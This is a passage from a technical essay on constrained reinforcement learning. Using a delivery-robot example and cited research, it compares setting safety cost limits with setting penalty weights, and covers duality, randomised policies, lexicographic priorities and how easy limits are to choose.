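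The equivalence between a limit and a penalty weight also depends on knowing how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, in which the designer knows only a range for some transition probability and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

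### The same limit implies different prices

Designers of real agents cannot draw the trade-off curve beforehand, so they set d without knowing how much return they will give up. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the curves for eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in fast movement. For each task they trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, repeated each setting ten times, and plotted return against cost.

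They also trained agents under explicit limits, using a Lagrangian method that adjusts the multiplier during training. In the navigation tasks the limits were 10 and 25:

| Task | Return at limit 10 | Return at limit 25 | Approximate gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal | 6.6 | 22.8 | 1.0 |
| Press buttons | 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| Drive in a circle | 42.4 | 41.8 | None |

The last column divides the change in return by the change in the cost the agents incurred. The stricter limit did not measurably reduce return in the circle task, but it removed most of the return in the goal task. Results varied widely between runs, and the tasks score reward differently, so the ratios are rough and not strictly comparable. Still, a researcher who applies a limit of 10 to all three tasks constrains the agent severely in one and hardly at all in another.

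The reward gained per unit of extra cost can also change within a task. For a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without going too fast, Spoor and colleagues found that the curve of reward against cost was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that. The last steep part cannot belong to the true trade-off curve, which never gets steeper as cost rises, so it probably reflects imperfect training or the smoothing of noisy results. Because of such differences, they recommend testing methods at several cost limits for each task, and suggest 5, 200 and 400 for the hopping robot.

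A change in the environment can change the penalty weight that a limit implies, even if the limit stays the same. Suppose the delivery robot's service road closes and its only alternative to the walkway is to wait at the depot for no reward. A limit of 0.5 then lets it deliver half its parcels, by the walkway. Its return falls from 6 to 4, and the implied weight on a close pass rises from 4 to 8. Under a fixed penalty weight of 5, the robot instead switches from the closed road to the walkway for every delivery, and its close passes rise from 0 to 1 per delivery. The designer can fix either the amount of risk or the weight on it, but has to accept changes in the other.

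### What happens below and above the limit

The best policy under a limit has a matching weight, but the two formulations rank the remaining policies differently. A limit only determines which policies are feasible, so an agent gains nothing by being safer than required and will take extra risk, up to the limit, whenever that brings any extra reward. With d = 2, the delivery robot uses its whole allowance and passes too close to someone twice per delivery. Always taking the walkway would halve that number and reduce its return by only 0.67, or about 8%. Most operators would probably accept that trade, but the constrained problem gives the robot no reason to make it.

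When the limit is too loose to affect the agent's behaviour, the multiplier is zero and the agent ignores safety. Suppose the town has a fourth route through a crowded market, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 5. Under a limit of 5, the robot has no reason to prefer the shortcut, which is just as fast and has one fewer close pass. Even a tiny penalty on each close pass would make it prefer the shortcut.

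For some requirements, it is correct to ignore improvement beyond the limit. Spoor and colleagues repeat an observation by Ray and co-workers that safety often *saturates*, meaning that once a system meets the threshold, further improvement makes it no safer. The force on a robot's joint may be like this, if loads below the joint's rating do no damage. Close passes are different, because each one carries some chance of an injury, and the second is as dangerous as the first. A limit therefore suits a quantity with a real threshold better than one that does harm in proportion to its amount.

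A cost limit does not distinguish between small and large violations. If the limit is 1 close pass per delivery, a policy that averages 1.01 is infeasible, and so is one that averages 50. This matters only when the agent cannot meet the limit, because the designer has then given it no basis for choosing the less harmful policy.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, respond to this gap by giving the agent a separate objective for situations where it cannot avoid a violation. Where it can avoid violations, the agent maximises reward and must keep its safety cost at zero. Elsewhere it ignores reward and minimises the discounted total of violations. Under the conditions of their proof for deterministic environments, this also leads the agent back to safety if a way back exists. The designer then has to provide a cost signal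 that measures how bad each violation is, not only whether one occurred.

### Wrong limits and wrong weights

Suppose again that the operator wants the walkway and would accept one close pass per delivery but not four. The main mistakes look much the same in both formulations.

| Mistake | With a limit | With a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Too permissive | d = 4: shortcut, return 10, cost 4 | λ = 0.5: shortcut, return 10, cost 4 |
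| Too strict | d = 0: detour, return 4, cost 0 | λ = 5: detour, return 4, cost 0 |
| Too strict, service road closed, waiting allowed | d = 0: no deliveries | λ = 9: no deliveries |
| Too strict, service road closed, delivery compulsory | d = 0.5: no feasible policy | λ = 9: walkway, return 8, cost 1 |

The robot behaves identically in the first three rows, and nothing in the optimisation indicates a problem. A robot that meets a limit of 4 complies, even though the operator would be appalled by its behaviour. Smaller mistakes have different effects in a limit than in a weight. Setting d = 1.1 instead of 1 adds one close pass in every ten deliveries, whereas a small error in a weight may change nothing or quadruple the number of close passes.

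The last row has no counterpart under a penalty. With any penalty weight, the agent can choose the highest-scoring policy available, but a limit may be impossible to meet. If the robot must deliver every parcel and the service road is closed, its safest route is the walkway, which has a cost of 1, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.5.

For any multiplier λ above 2/3, the walkway maximizes the Lagrangian, giving g(λ) = 8 − λ + 0.5λ = 8 − 0.5λ. This keeps falling without bound as λ rises, so the dual problem has no solution. A typical learning program adds a small multiple of the excess cost to λ after each round of training. With a multiple of 0.1 and an excess of 0.5, λ rises by 0.05 every round and reaches about 50 after a thousand rounds, with the robot still on the walkway. In a neural network, the growing multiplier would also make the reward negligible next to the penalty, affecting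 training as very large penalties do.

Paternain and colleagues note that an infeasible problem has an infinite multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues consider this useful, because a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that the constraint cannot be satisfied. An engineer who uses a fixed weight gets no such warning. However, an engineer who sees only that the multiplier is growing may not be able to tell an impossible limit from a difficult one until training has run for a long time.

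Limits that can each be met alone may also be impossible to meet together. With the service road open, suppose the company allows 0.5 close passes and 1.5 units of battery charge per delivery, and that the detour uses 3 units of charge and the other routes use 1. The battery limit restricts the detour to a quarter of deliveries. The other three quarters then bring the average to at least 0.75 close passes per delivery, which is over the safety limit. A designer has to consider two limits together, as with two weights.

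### Three versions of the claim

People who say that a constraint leaves the designer with the same tuning problem may mean quite different things.

Every feasible limit has a matching penalty weight, so the designer chooses how much reward to trade for safety either way. The slope argument and the zero-gap theorem prove this when reward and cost are expected totals, the environment is known and the agent may use any policy. The result concerns which policies are optimal. The designer can set a limit d without knowing the matching weight λ*, and finding λ* generally requires solving the constrained problem first. This correspondence is specific to one task, because a new route or a different reward changes the weight that matches a given limit.

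The practical version is that people find d as they find λ, by training an agent, looking at the result and trying another value. An operator who sees a return of 6 at d = 0.5, and learns that d = 1 would give 8, is likely to reconsider the limit by weighing reward against close passes directly. Ganai and colleagues write that the threshold "often requires much tuning" and relies on prior knowledge of the environment. Spoor and colleagues complain that researchers often set the limit to an arbitrary value without considering how restrictive it is. Both remarks suggest that the number often does not come from a real safety requirement. However, neither group measured how much effort designers spend on choosing the limit, and both were explaining why their own work was needed. The practical version is false in some cases, such as the network contracts that Altman described, where a customer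 supplies the limit and nobody tunes it.

The strong version, that constraints gain the designer nothing, does not follow from the other two. On any given day, each thermostat setting corresponds to a fuel valve setting that produces the same room temperature. Most people still find the thermostat easier to use because they know what temperature they want but not how much fuel it takes. Ramirez and colleagues similarly argue that a limit specifies the outcome in its own units, while a weight specifies only a rate of exchange. Paternain and colleagues proved the two formulations equivalent but still consider specifying the constrained problem "often considerably simpler", though their experiments did not test whether designers find it so.

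## Is there always a penalty weight that gives the constrained policy?

Every feasible limit has a matching penalty weight, but training an agent with that weight may still produce the wrong policy. With a limit of two close passes per delivery, the delivery robot should take the walkway on two thirds of its deliveries and the shortcut on the other third. But at the matching weight of 2/3, this policy scores the same as either route alone and every other mixture of the two.

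| Policy | Return | Close passes per delivery | Score at λ = 2/3 | Meets d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always walkway | 8 | 1 | 7.33 | Yes |
| Two thirds walkway, one third shortcut | 8.67 | 2 | 7.33 | Yes |
| Half walkway, half shortcut | 9 | 2.5 | 7.33 | No |
| Always shortcut | 10 | 4 | 7.33 | No |

A program that maximises the penalised score may return any policy in the table, not necessarily the right mixture. Adjusting the weight doesn't help, because a slightly higher weight makes the robot always take the walkway and a slightly lower one makes it always take the shortcut.

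The same thing happens in every CMDP whose best policy has to randomise. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has an optimal policy that is *deterministic*, meaning that it takes one fixed action in each state. At the matching weight, at least one deterministic policy therefore scores as well as the right one in the penalised problem, even though it either breaks the limit or earns less. In his 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that knowing the right weight is enough.

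He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each move a third of the time, Alice can expect the same winnings from any strategy, including playing rock every time. But only the even mixture protects her if Bob changes his strategy. If she always plays rock, he can beat her by playing paper.

In the Lagrangian game, the opponent who sets the multiplier λ has the same role as Bob. If the robot always takes the shortcut, the opponent can lower its value without limit. If it always takes the walkway, the opponent can hold its value to 8. The right mixture uses exactly the allowance, so its value is 8.67 whatever λ the opponent picks. With a fixed weight, there is no opponent to guard against, so the robot has no reason to prefer that mixture.

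### Why the best policy can depend on the starting state

A smaller example from Szepesvári's post has two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay or move right, and an agent on the right can only stay. The numbers, written as a reward and a safety cost, are as follows, where a negative cost reduces the total cost.

| State | Action | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stay | 0 | 0 |
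| Left | Move right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Stay | 1 | −1 |

The limit on the expected cost is 0. To keep the calculation short, Szepesvári sets the discount factor to 0, so only the first step counts. Let β be the chance that the agent starts on the left, and q the probability that it moves right when it does. Then

J_r = βq + (1 − β) and J_c = βq − (1 − β)

The return rises with q, so the best policy moves right as often as the limit allows. If β is at most 1/2, the agent can always move right. If β is larger, the limit requires q ≤ (1 − β)/β.

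| Chance of starting on the left (β) | Best probability of moving right (q) | Return | Best return without randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal policy depends on β because the limit applies to the average over all starts. Runs that begin on the right have negative cost, which lets the agent incur more cost in runs that begin on the left. Suppose an engineer trains the agent with β = 0.6 and a customer then uses it where β is 0.75, with both states unchanged. The agent still moves right two thirds of the time, and its expected cost becomes 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is over the limit. This problem would not arise in an ordinary MDP, because some policy is optimal from every starting state.

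The penalty weight cannot compensate for the change. For every β between 1/2 and 1, the matching weight is 1, so moving right scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. The penalised problem therefore looks the same for all these values of β, even though the correct value of q falls from 1 to 0.

A CMDP needs only a little randomness. According to a result in Altman's book, which Szepesvári cites, a problem with n limits always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. With a single safety limit, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, however many states the problem has.

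### Policies that may not randomise

Some designers will not accept even that much randomness. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that rolls a die to choose what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. He expects the same objections in autonomous driving. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would let an engineer reproduce a decision, but they would not help the operator explain to an injured pedestrian why the robot took the shortcut that day.

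Allowing only deterministic policies can greatly reduce the achievable reward. When β is just above 1/2 in the two-state example, the best feasible policy earns almost 1, while the best feasible deterministic policy earns about 0.5, the least any policy can earn in that example.

It can also make the limits hard to check. If an agent may randomise and all costs share one discount factor, a linear program can determine whether any policy meets a set of limits. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that the same question is NP-hard for deterministic policies, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large problem. Szepesvári explains the proof by turning a famous puzzle into a CMDP:

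1. Take a map of N places joined by one-way roads. The puzzle asks whether some round trip visits every place exactly once.
2. Let an agent travel on this map with a discount factor of 1/2. It earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting place and nothing otherwise.
3. If the agent returns every N steps, its total is 1/(1 − (1/2)^N). With four places, this is about 1.067. Returning every three steps would give about 1.143, and never returning would give 1.
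4. Add two constraints that together force the total to equal 1/(1 − (1/2)^N), so the agent has to return after exactly N steps.
5. A deterministic agent always leaves a place by the same road. If it reached some other place twice before getting back to the start, it would repeat that loop for ever. It therefore has to visit every place once.

A fast way to check whether any deterministic policy meets the limits would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a fast way to do that.

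Without randomness, a limit may also have no matching weight. Suppose the delivery robot gets a fourth route, a canal path with a reward of 8.5 and 2 close passes. If d = 2 and the robot can't choose randomly, the canal path is the best feasible route. Under a penalty it scores 8.5 − 2λ, which beats the shortcut only if λ is above 0.75 and beats the walkway only if λ is below 0.5, so no weight selects it. On the chart of reward against cost, the canal path lies slightly below the straight line from the walkway to the shortcut. A robot that may randomise can reach that line by mixing those two routes, which earns 8.67 under the same limit, more than the canal path.

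### What this means for the reward hypothesis

Szepesvári concludes that a CMDP can be written as a linear program, but not in general as an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, and Szepesvári considers this limiting for anyone whose problem includes constraints. He still considers single-reward methods useful, since an algorithm can improve the policy with them while it keeps readjusting the weights.

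Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over everything that might happen to the agent. They then prove that a single reward can express such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of these come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

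- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** a designer who prefers A to B still does so after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

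The fifth axiom, which concerns time, requires that putting the same event before two lotteries scales the strength of the designer's preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that event.

Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that preferences based on a limit can violate both independence and continuity. The company's preferences in the delivery robot example with d = 2 also violate both. The company prefers the walkway to the shortcut because the shortcut breaks the limit. If a coin toss sends the robot on the detour half the time in both cases, the walkway and detour together earn 6 with 0.5 close passes, while the shortcut and detour earn 7 with 2 close passes. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers the option with the shortcut, a reversal that independence rules out.

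The company's preferences violate continuity. The company prefers the walkway to the detour and the detour to the shortcut, so continuity requires some mixture of the walkway and the shortcut to be exactly as good as the detour. No mixture is, because those with up to one third of the shortcut are feasible and earn at least 8, which is better than the detour's 4, and those with more of it are infeasible and therefore worse than the detour.

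Whether these violations count against CMDPs or against the reward hypothesis depends on whether the axioms are requirements of rationality. Someone who thinks independence is one will find it strange that the shortcut becomes acceptable because the coin could have sent the robot elsewhere. But an operator whose licence caps the average number of incidents across a fleet has preferences of this kind, since a robot that takes less risk lets another take more without exceeding the cap. Bowling and colleagues' theorem shows what else someone must accept if they accept the reward hypothesis, but they neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis as a whole.

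### Why a neural network can miss the constrained policy

Neural networks raise a similar problem to the ban on randomness, because a network may not be able to represent the mixture that fills a dip in the trade-off curve. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate what then goes wrong with a problem in one variable, adapted from work by Degrave and Korshunova:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

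Here cos x is the loss to minimize and sin x is the safety cost. As x rises from 0 to π/2, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and the cost rises from 0 to 1. If the cost can be at most ε = 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where the cost equals the limit and the loss is about 0.87.

The penalised problem is to minimise cos x + c sin x for a fixed weight c. This function is concave between 0 and π/2 (its graph curves downwards), so its lowest point is always at one of the two ends. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2.

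| Weight | Solution | Loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| c < 1 | x = π/2 | 0 | 1, twice the limit |
| c = 1 | x = 0 or x = π/2 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| c > 1 | x = 0 | 1 | 0 |

The delivery robot's right policy tied for the best score at the matching weight, but no weight makes the right answer to the cosine problem even tie for best. The Lagrange multiplier for ε = 0.5 is about 0.58. With that weight, the penalised objective reaches its highest value in the range, about 1.15, at the right answer, x = π/6, so a program that minimises the objective moves away from it.

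Tossing a coin between x = 0 and x = π/2 would give an average loss of 0.5 and an average cost of 0.5. This meets the limit on average, with a lower loss than the constrained solution's 0.87. If such mixtures were allowed, a weight of 1 would support the best one, just as a weight of 2/3 supports the delivery robot's. The problem arises because x has to be a single number.

A similar problem can arise when a network represents the policy. The zero-gap proof by Paternain and colleagues relies on averaging the occupancy measures of two policies, and a given network may be unable to represent the resulting policy. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally produce that policy. For example, the robot might go left around an obstacle with one set of parameters and right with another, but hit the obstacle with their average.

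An engineer could store both networks and toss a coin before each run. But training with a changing multiplier can pass through thousands of different policies, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Calvo-Fullana and co-workers, calls storing the whole sequence impractical.

Paternain and colleagues' bound for networks limits how serious this problem can be, but it applies only if the network can closely match every policy, including randomised ones. A small network, or one that outputs a single action in each state, may not meet that condition.

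Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer cannot easily tell whether a limit falls in a dip, because that requires knowing the trade-off curve near the limit, which means having already solved the constrained problem. Their example proves that a fixed weight can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often trained agents' trade-off curves have large dips.

They also found that a multiplier that changes during training could reach the right answer at every limit they tried, provided it responded strongly enough to the current violation as well as to the accumulated past ones. At the correct multiplier, x = π/6 is a local maximum of the penalised objective, and the changing multiplier keeps x there much as a person balances a broom on their palm by moving their hand.

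### Giving the multiplier to the policy

A multiplier can also keep changing after training ends. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues developed this method for tasks such as a monitoring problem in which an agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base, the agent can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

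A designer who uses fixed weights gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at one site and λ₂ for each step at the other. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two sites. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent goes to that site and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, all policies earn the same reward. The task is easy, because an agent that chooses between its two actions with a fair coin toss at every step spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

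Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the state that the policy receives as input. The method has two phases:

1. During training, the program samples many combinations of states and multipliers. It trains one policy to maximise the weighted reward for whatever multipliers it receives, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.
2. During use, the multipliers start at zero and change at regular intervals. For a safety cost, the update is λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost since the last update − d)), where η is a step size that the designer chooses.

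The delivery robot example shows how this solves the problem of ties. Let d = 2 and η = 0.1, with an update after every delivery. While λ is below 2/3, the robot takes the shortcut, which exceeds the limit by two close passes and raises λ by 0.2. After four deliveries λ is 0.8 and the robot switches to the walkway, which lowers λ by 0.1 each time. Two deliveries later λ is 0.6, so the robot takes the shortcut once and λ returns to 0.8. From then on it repeats two walkways and one shortcut. This is the right mixture, with an average of 2 close passes and an average return of 8.67.

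The robot achieves this without choosing actions at random, because λ records how far it has gone over its allowance. An engineer can reproduce and explain each choice. This is consistent with Szepesvári's result, which concerns MDPs with the same states as the original problem. Here the state also includes λ.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an agent run in this way meets every limit in the long-run average. Its average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B is the largest possible difference between a step's cost and the limit. For the delivery robot, B is 2, so the loss is at most 0.2 per delivery. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with some margin, and that the agent's policy has learned the best response to every multiplier.

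In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. After a million training iterations, it was run 100 times, for 200,000 steps each, and met all four requirements in every run.

The guarantee covers only the long run. The delivery robot begins with four shortcuts in a row, which result in 16 close passes where the limit allows 8. It never fully makes up for the excess, but the effect on the average shrinks as deliveries add up. A smaller η brings the guaranteed reward closer to the optimum but makes the robot slower to react. With η = 0.01, it would take the shortcut 34 times before first switching to the walkway.

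### Putting safety first and reward second

A designer can avoid choosing a weight or a limit by giving safety absolute priority. The agent first looks for the policies with the lowest risk, and uses reward only to choose among them. This ordering is called *lexicographic* because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives this rule from axioms about a designer's preferences. It builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that preferences which satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, can be expressed by a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order. The theorem does not determine how long the list must be.

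Shakerinava and colleagues find a condition under which two are enough. Their *Safety First* axiom treats one outcome as infinitely bad, so any lottery that gives it a nonzero probability is worse than every lottery that does not. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, so a designer can trade those off in the usual way. They also assume *memorylessness*, meaning that past events do not change the designer's preferences about the future, except that some events end the task. The designer then compares policies first by their probability of staying safe and, when these are equal, by their expected reward given that they stay safe.

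In one example, an agent can go left or right. From one starting state, the right side offers a high reward but is more dangerous than the left, so the agent goes left. From another, the two sides are equally dangerous, so the agent goes right for the reward.

A lexicographic MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and remains optimal from every starting state, as long as the discount factors are below 1. CMDPs lack both properties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (NeurIPS) presents this contrast as one of its main results. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the axioms each model violates. CMDPs violate both independence and continuity, while lexicographic MDPs violate only continuity, so neither property depends on continuity.

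When the agent can avoid all risk, the lexicographic rule selects the same policy as a limit of zero, so the delivery robot takes the detour. When some risk is unavoidable, no policy can meet a limit of zero. The lexicographic rule then selects the same policy as a limit set at the lowest achievable risk, and the designer does not need to know that level in advance.

When every action carries some risk, giving safety absolute priority can sacrifice a lot of reward for a small reduction in risk. Suppose the detour injures someone in 100 out of 100 million deliveries, and the walkway in 101. Under a lexicographic rule the robot always takes the detour, and the company gives up 400 million units of reward to prevent one injury. The robot would make the same choice if the difference in risk were a million times smaller. If it can also wait at the depot without risk, it never delivers anything.

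The rule also gives reward little influence on an agent that learns from data. Two estimates of risk are almost never exactly equal, so there is rarely a tie for reward to break. If the walkway and the detour were equally safe, a chance error in the ninth decimal place could lead the agent to choose the detour, even though the walkway earns twice as much.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. They suggest keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment, as a possible use. They also mention earlier work by Wray and co-workers that allows each objective some slack, so that an agent may accept slightly more risk than the minimum to earn more reward. This would let the delivery robot take the walkway, but someone would again have to choose a limit, this time on the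 extra risk.

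## Is a cost limit easier to choose than a penalty weight?

A limit and its matching weight can describe the same best policy, but a designer needs different knowledge to set each of them. A designer who knows how many close passes the city permits can easily set a limit for the delivery robot, and one who knows how much compensation the company pays for each close pass can set a weight just as easily. Those who prefer limits believe designers more often have the first kind of knowledge.

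### A number in the units of the harm

The delivery robot's limit is a number of close passes per delivery, so a city official can judge it without knowing anything about the reward. The limit also stays the same when an engineer rescales the reward, whereas a penalty weight has to change. Ramirez and colleagues argue that limits therefore carry over more naturally from one task to another.

A limit depends instead on how the designer totals the cost. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, remove this dependence by using only yes-or-no costs. The cost is 1 at every step where the agent shows a certain behaviour and 0 otherwise. Dividing the expected total by the discounted number of steps gives a share of time:

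J_c(π) / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T) = share of time spent on the behaviour

If the cost is the fraction of time the agent breaks a requirement, the limit is always a number between 0 and 1. In work on video game characters, Roy and colleagues gave an agent the task of reaching a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. A designer can turn these requirements into limits of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.01 before training.

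They also tried to produce the same behaviour with fixed penalties. For each requirement they tested seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination of weights.

| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None |

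All seven penalty weights satisfied the marker requirement when it was the only one, so a penalty is easy to set for a single requirement that hardly interferes with the task. The grid of weights was coarse, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search would have helped. But each new requirement multiplied the number of weight combinations by seven, while a designer using limits only has to specify one more number.

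Roy and colleagues concede that limits can be hard to choose by intuition when costs are not yes-or-no. They describe earlier researchers who trained an agent without constraints, looked at how much cost it incurred, and picked limits from that range. A limit chosen this way still depends on the reward, because the reward determines what the unconstrained agent does. Yes-or-no costs make this step unnecessary, but they discard information about severity, since a robot incurs the same cost of 1 for brushing someone's sleeve as for knocking someone over.

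### Limits from outside the project

Ray and colleagues point out that safety engineers already think in terms of constraints. These engineers try to keep a system away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and organisations such as NASA publish requirements for this. A designer can often turn such a requirement into a limit, but no formula turns it into a penalty weight that the designer could check before training. OpenAI cites traffic safety standards as an example of a constraint for a self-driving car, and suggests that governments might one day base standards on measurements of how safe AI systems are.

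Some limits come from physical facts. Ramirez and colleagues mention models that have to run on a user's device, where a model that exceeds the memory limit cannot be deployed. The designer reads the limit off the device's specification and does not have to decide how much accuracy to give up to save a megabyte.

Ray and colleagues think most safety requirements have a saturation point, a level of cost below which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer, and that the limit should be set there. They prefer constraints to multi-objective methods, which look for good compromises between several goals, partly because those methods have no standard way to express a saturation point.

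However, their own method of comparing agents still counts reductions in cost below the limit. If two agents meet the limit and earn the same return, the researchers prefer the one that had fewer unsafe events during training, reasoning that equal amounts of cost usually correspond to equal amounts of risk. On that view, an agent with 10 unsafe steps is safer than one with 20, even if the limit is 25.

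Ray and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that safety costs transfer well between tasks. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person is relevant whatever the robot builds. Even if costs do transfer, the same limit can be harmless in one task and severely hamper the agent in another, as Spoor and co-workers found.

### Relaxing a limit in the open

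Other people can also see the effect of a change more easily when it is made to a limit than to a weight. If an engineer lowers the delivery robot's weight from 3 to 0.6, the robot makes four times as many close passes, but a colleague reading the change might take it for routine tuning. With a limit, the engineer would have to raise the permitted number of close passes per delivery from one to four, and anyone who read that could object.

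Ramirez and colleagues consider this a more fundamental problem with penalties than the effort of tuning them. They describe a classifier that is supposed to treat two groups equally. If its developers lower the penalty on unequal treatment, accuracy improves, and they can report the accuracy without stating how large the gap between the groups has become. A stated limit is a claim that is true or false, so outsiders can check and dispute it.

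This argument rests on how the two formulations work, and Ramirez and colleagues do not measure how often developers relax requirements without anyone noticing. Much of the benefit also comes from stating the limit, however developers train the system. A company could publish a maximum of one close pass per delivery, train its robots with a penalty, and withdraw any robot that exceeded the maximum in testing. The company might need many training runs to meet the limit, but the public could hold it to the same standard.

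Even when a company publishes its limit, an engineer can still quietly loosen the constraint. The engineer can leave the limit at one close pass but redefine a close pass as anything under half a metre instead of one metre. To hold the company to its limit, an outsider has to know how it counts the cost.

### When nobody supplies a limit

Many designers have no law, standard or specification to consult. Ray and colleagues included safety costs in Safety Gym but deliberately left the limit to the designer. In their own experiments, they used a limit of 25 for every robot and task and gave no reason for the number. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, so an agent could do something unsafe 2.5% of the time and still comply.

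The number has since become a convention. *SGPC* (2026), which introduces a method for keeping an agent's cost steadily under its limit, reports results at "the default cost limit of 25" for simulated robots, including a two-legged walker. A shared default lets researchers compare methods on a benchmark, but it doesn't help someone decide how many unsafe steps a real robot may take.

For some kinds of harm, any limit would be arbitrary. A delivery robot's noise, for example, disturbs a few more residents with every decibel, so no particular level separates acceptable from unacceptable noise. Ramirez and colleagues therefore advise designers to decide first whether something is a requirement or a preference, and to use a penalty for preferences.

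A weight can also come from outside the project. If a court or an insurer makes the company pay the equivalent of 2 units of reward for every close pass, and the company cares only about its finances, then λ = 2 is the correct weight. That company would find a limit harder to set, because it would need the whole trade-off curve to find the limit that matches a weight of 2.

### When every route becomes twice as risky

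The environment usually changes after a designer sets a limit or a weight. Suppose the town becomes busier and close passes double, to 2 on the walkway and 8 on the shortcut, while the detour still has none. The rewards stay at 4 for the detour, 8 for the walkway and 10 for the shortcut. Before the change, the walkway was the best choice under both a weight of 1 and a limit of 1.

With λ = 1, the detour now scores 4, the walkway 6 and the shortcut 2, so the robot keeps to the walkway. With d = 1, it can take the walkway on only half of its deliveries and takes the detour on the rest.

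| | Policy | Return | Close passes per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change, either method | Walkway | 8 | 1 |
| After the change, λ = 1 | Walkway | 8 | 2 |
| After the change, d = 1 | Half detour, half walkway | 6 | 1 |

With the penalty, the return stayed the same but the risk doubled, while with the limit, the return fell by a quarter and the risk stayed the same. Which result is better depends on how bad a close pass is. If avoiding one close pass is worth v units of reward, the penalty's result is worth 8 − 2v and the limit's is worth 6 − v. The penalty therefore gives the better result when v is below 2, and the limit does when v is above 2.

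The result for the penalty also depends on which weight the designer chose. Before the change, any weight between 2/3 and 4 selected the walkway, so a designer who tuned the weight by watching the robot could have stopped at 1 or at 3 and seen the same behavior. After the change, the walkway scores only 2 with λ = 3, so the robot switches to the detour and close passes fall to zero, whereas with λ = 1 they double.

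A limit does worse when the measured cost doubles but the true cost doesn't. If a faulty sensor counts every close pass twice, a robot with d = 1 also takes the detour half the time, giving up 2 units of reward per delivery to meet a limit it was already meeting. With λ = 1, the robot stays on the walkway, which is still the right choice.

These results all assume that the robot learns the new costs and adapts. A robot whose policy stays fixed after training keeps taking the walkway under either method, and so breaks its limit. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about constrained training in general, citing a study of diabetes control in which trained agents violated safety requirements on new simulated patients. A robot that keeps adjusting its multiplier during use, as in the method of Calvo-Fullana and co-workers, would return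 to its limit in the long run.

The other remedy is retraining, which can be slow. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) note that current constrained methods are hard to adapt when the safety cost changes, such as when obstacles move. Their method keeps what the agent has learned about the environment separate from a small set of weights that describe rewards and costs, so engineers can update the weights without retraining the whole network.

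### Prices and quantities

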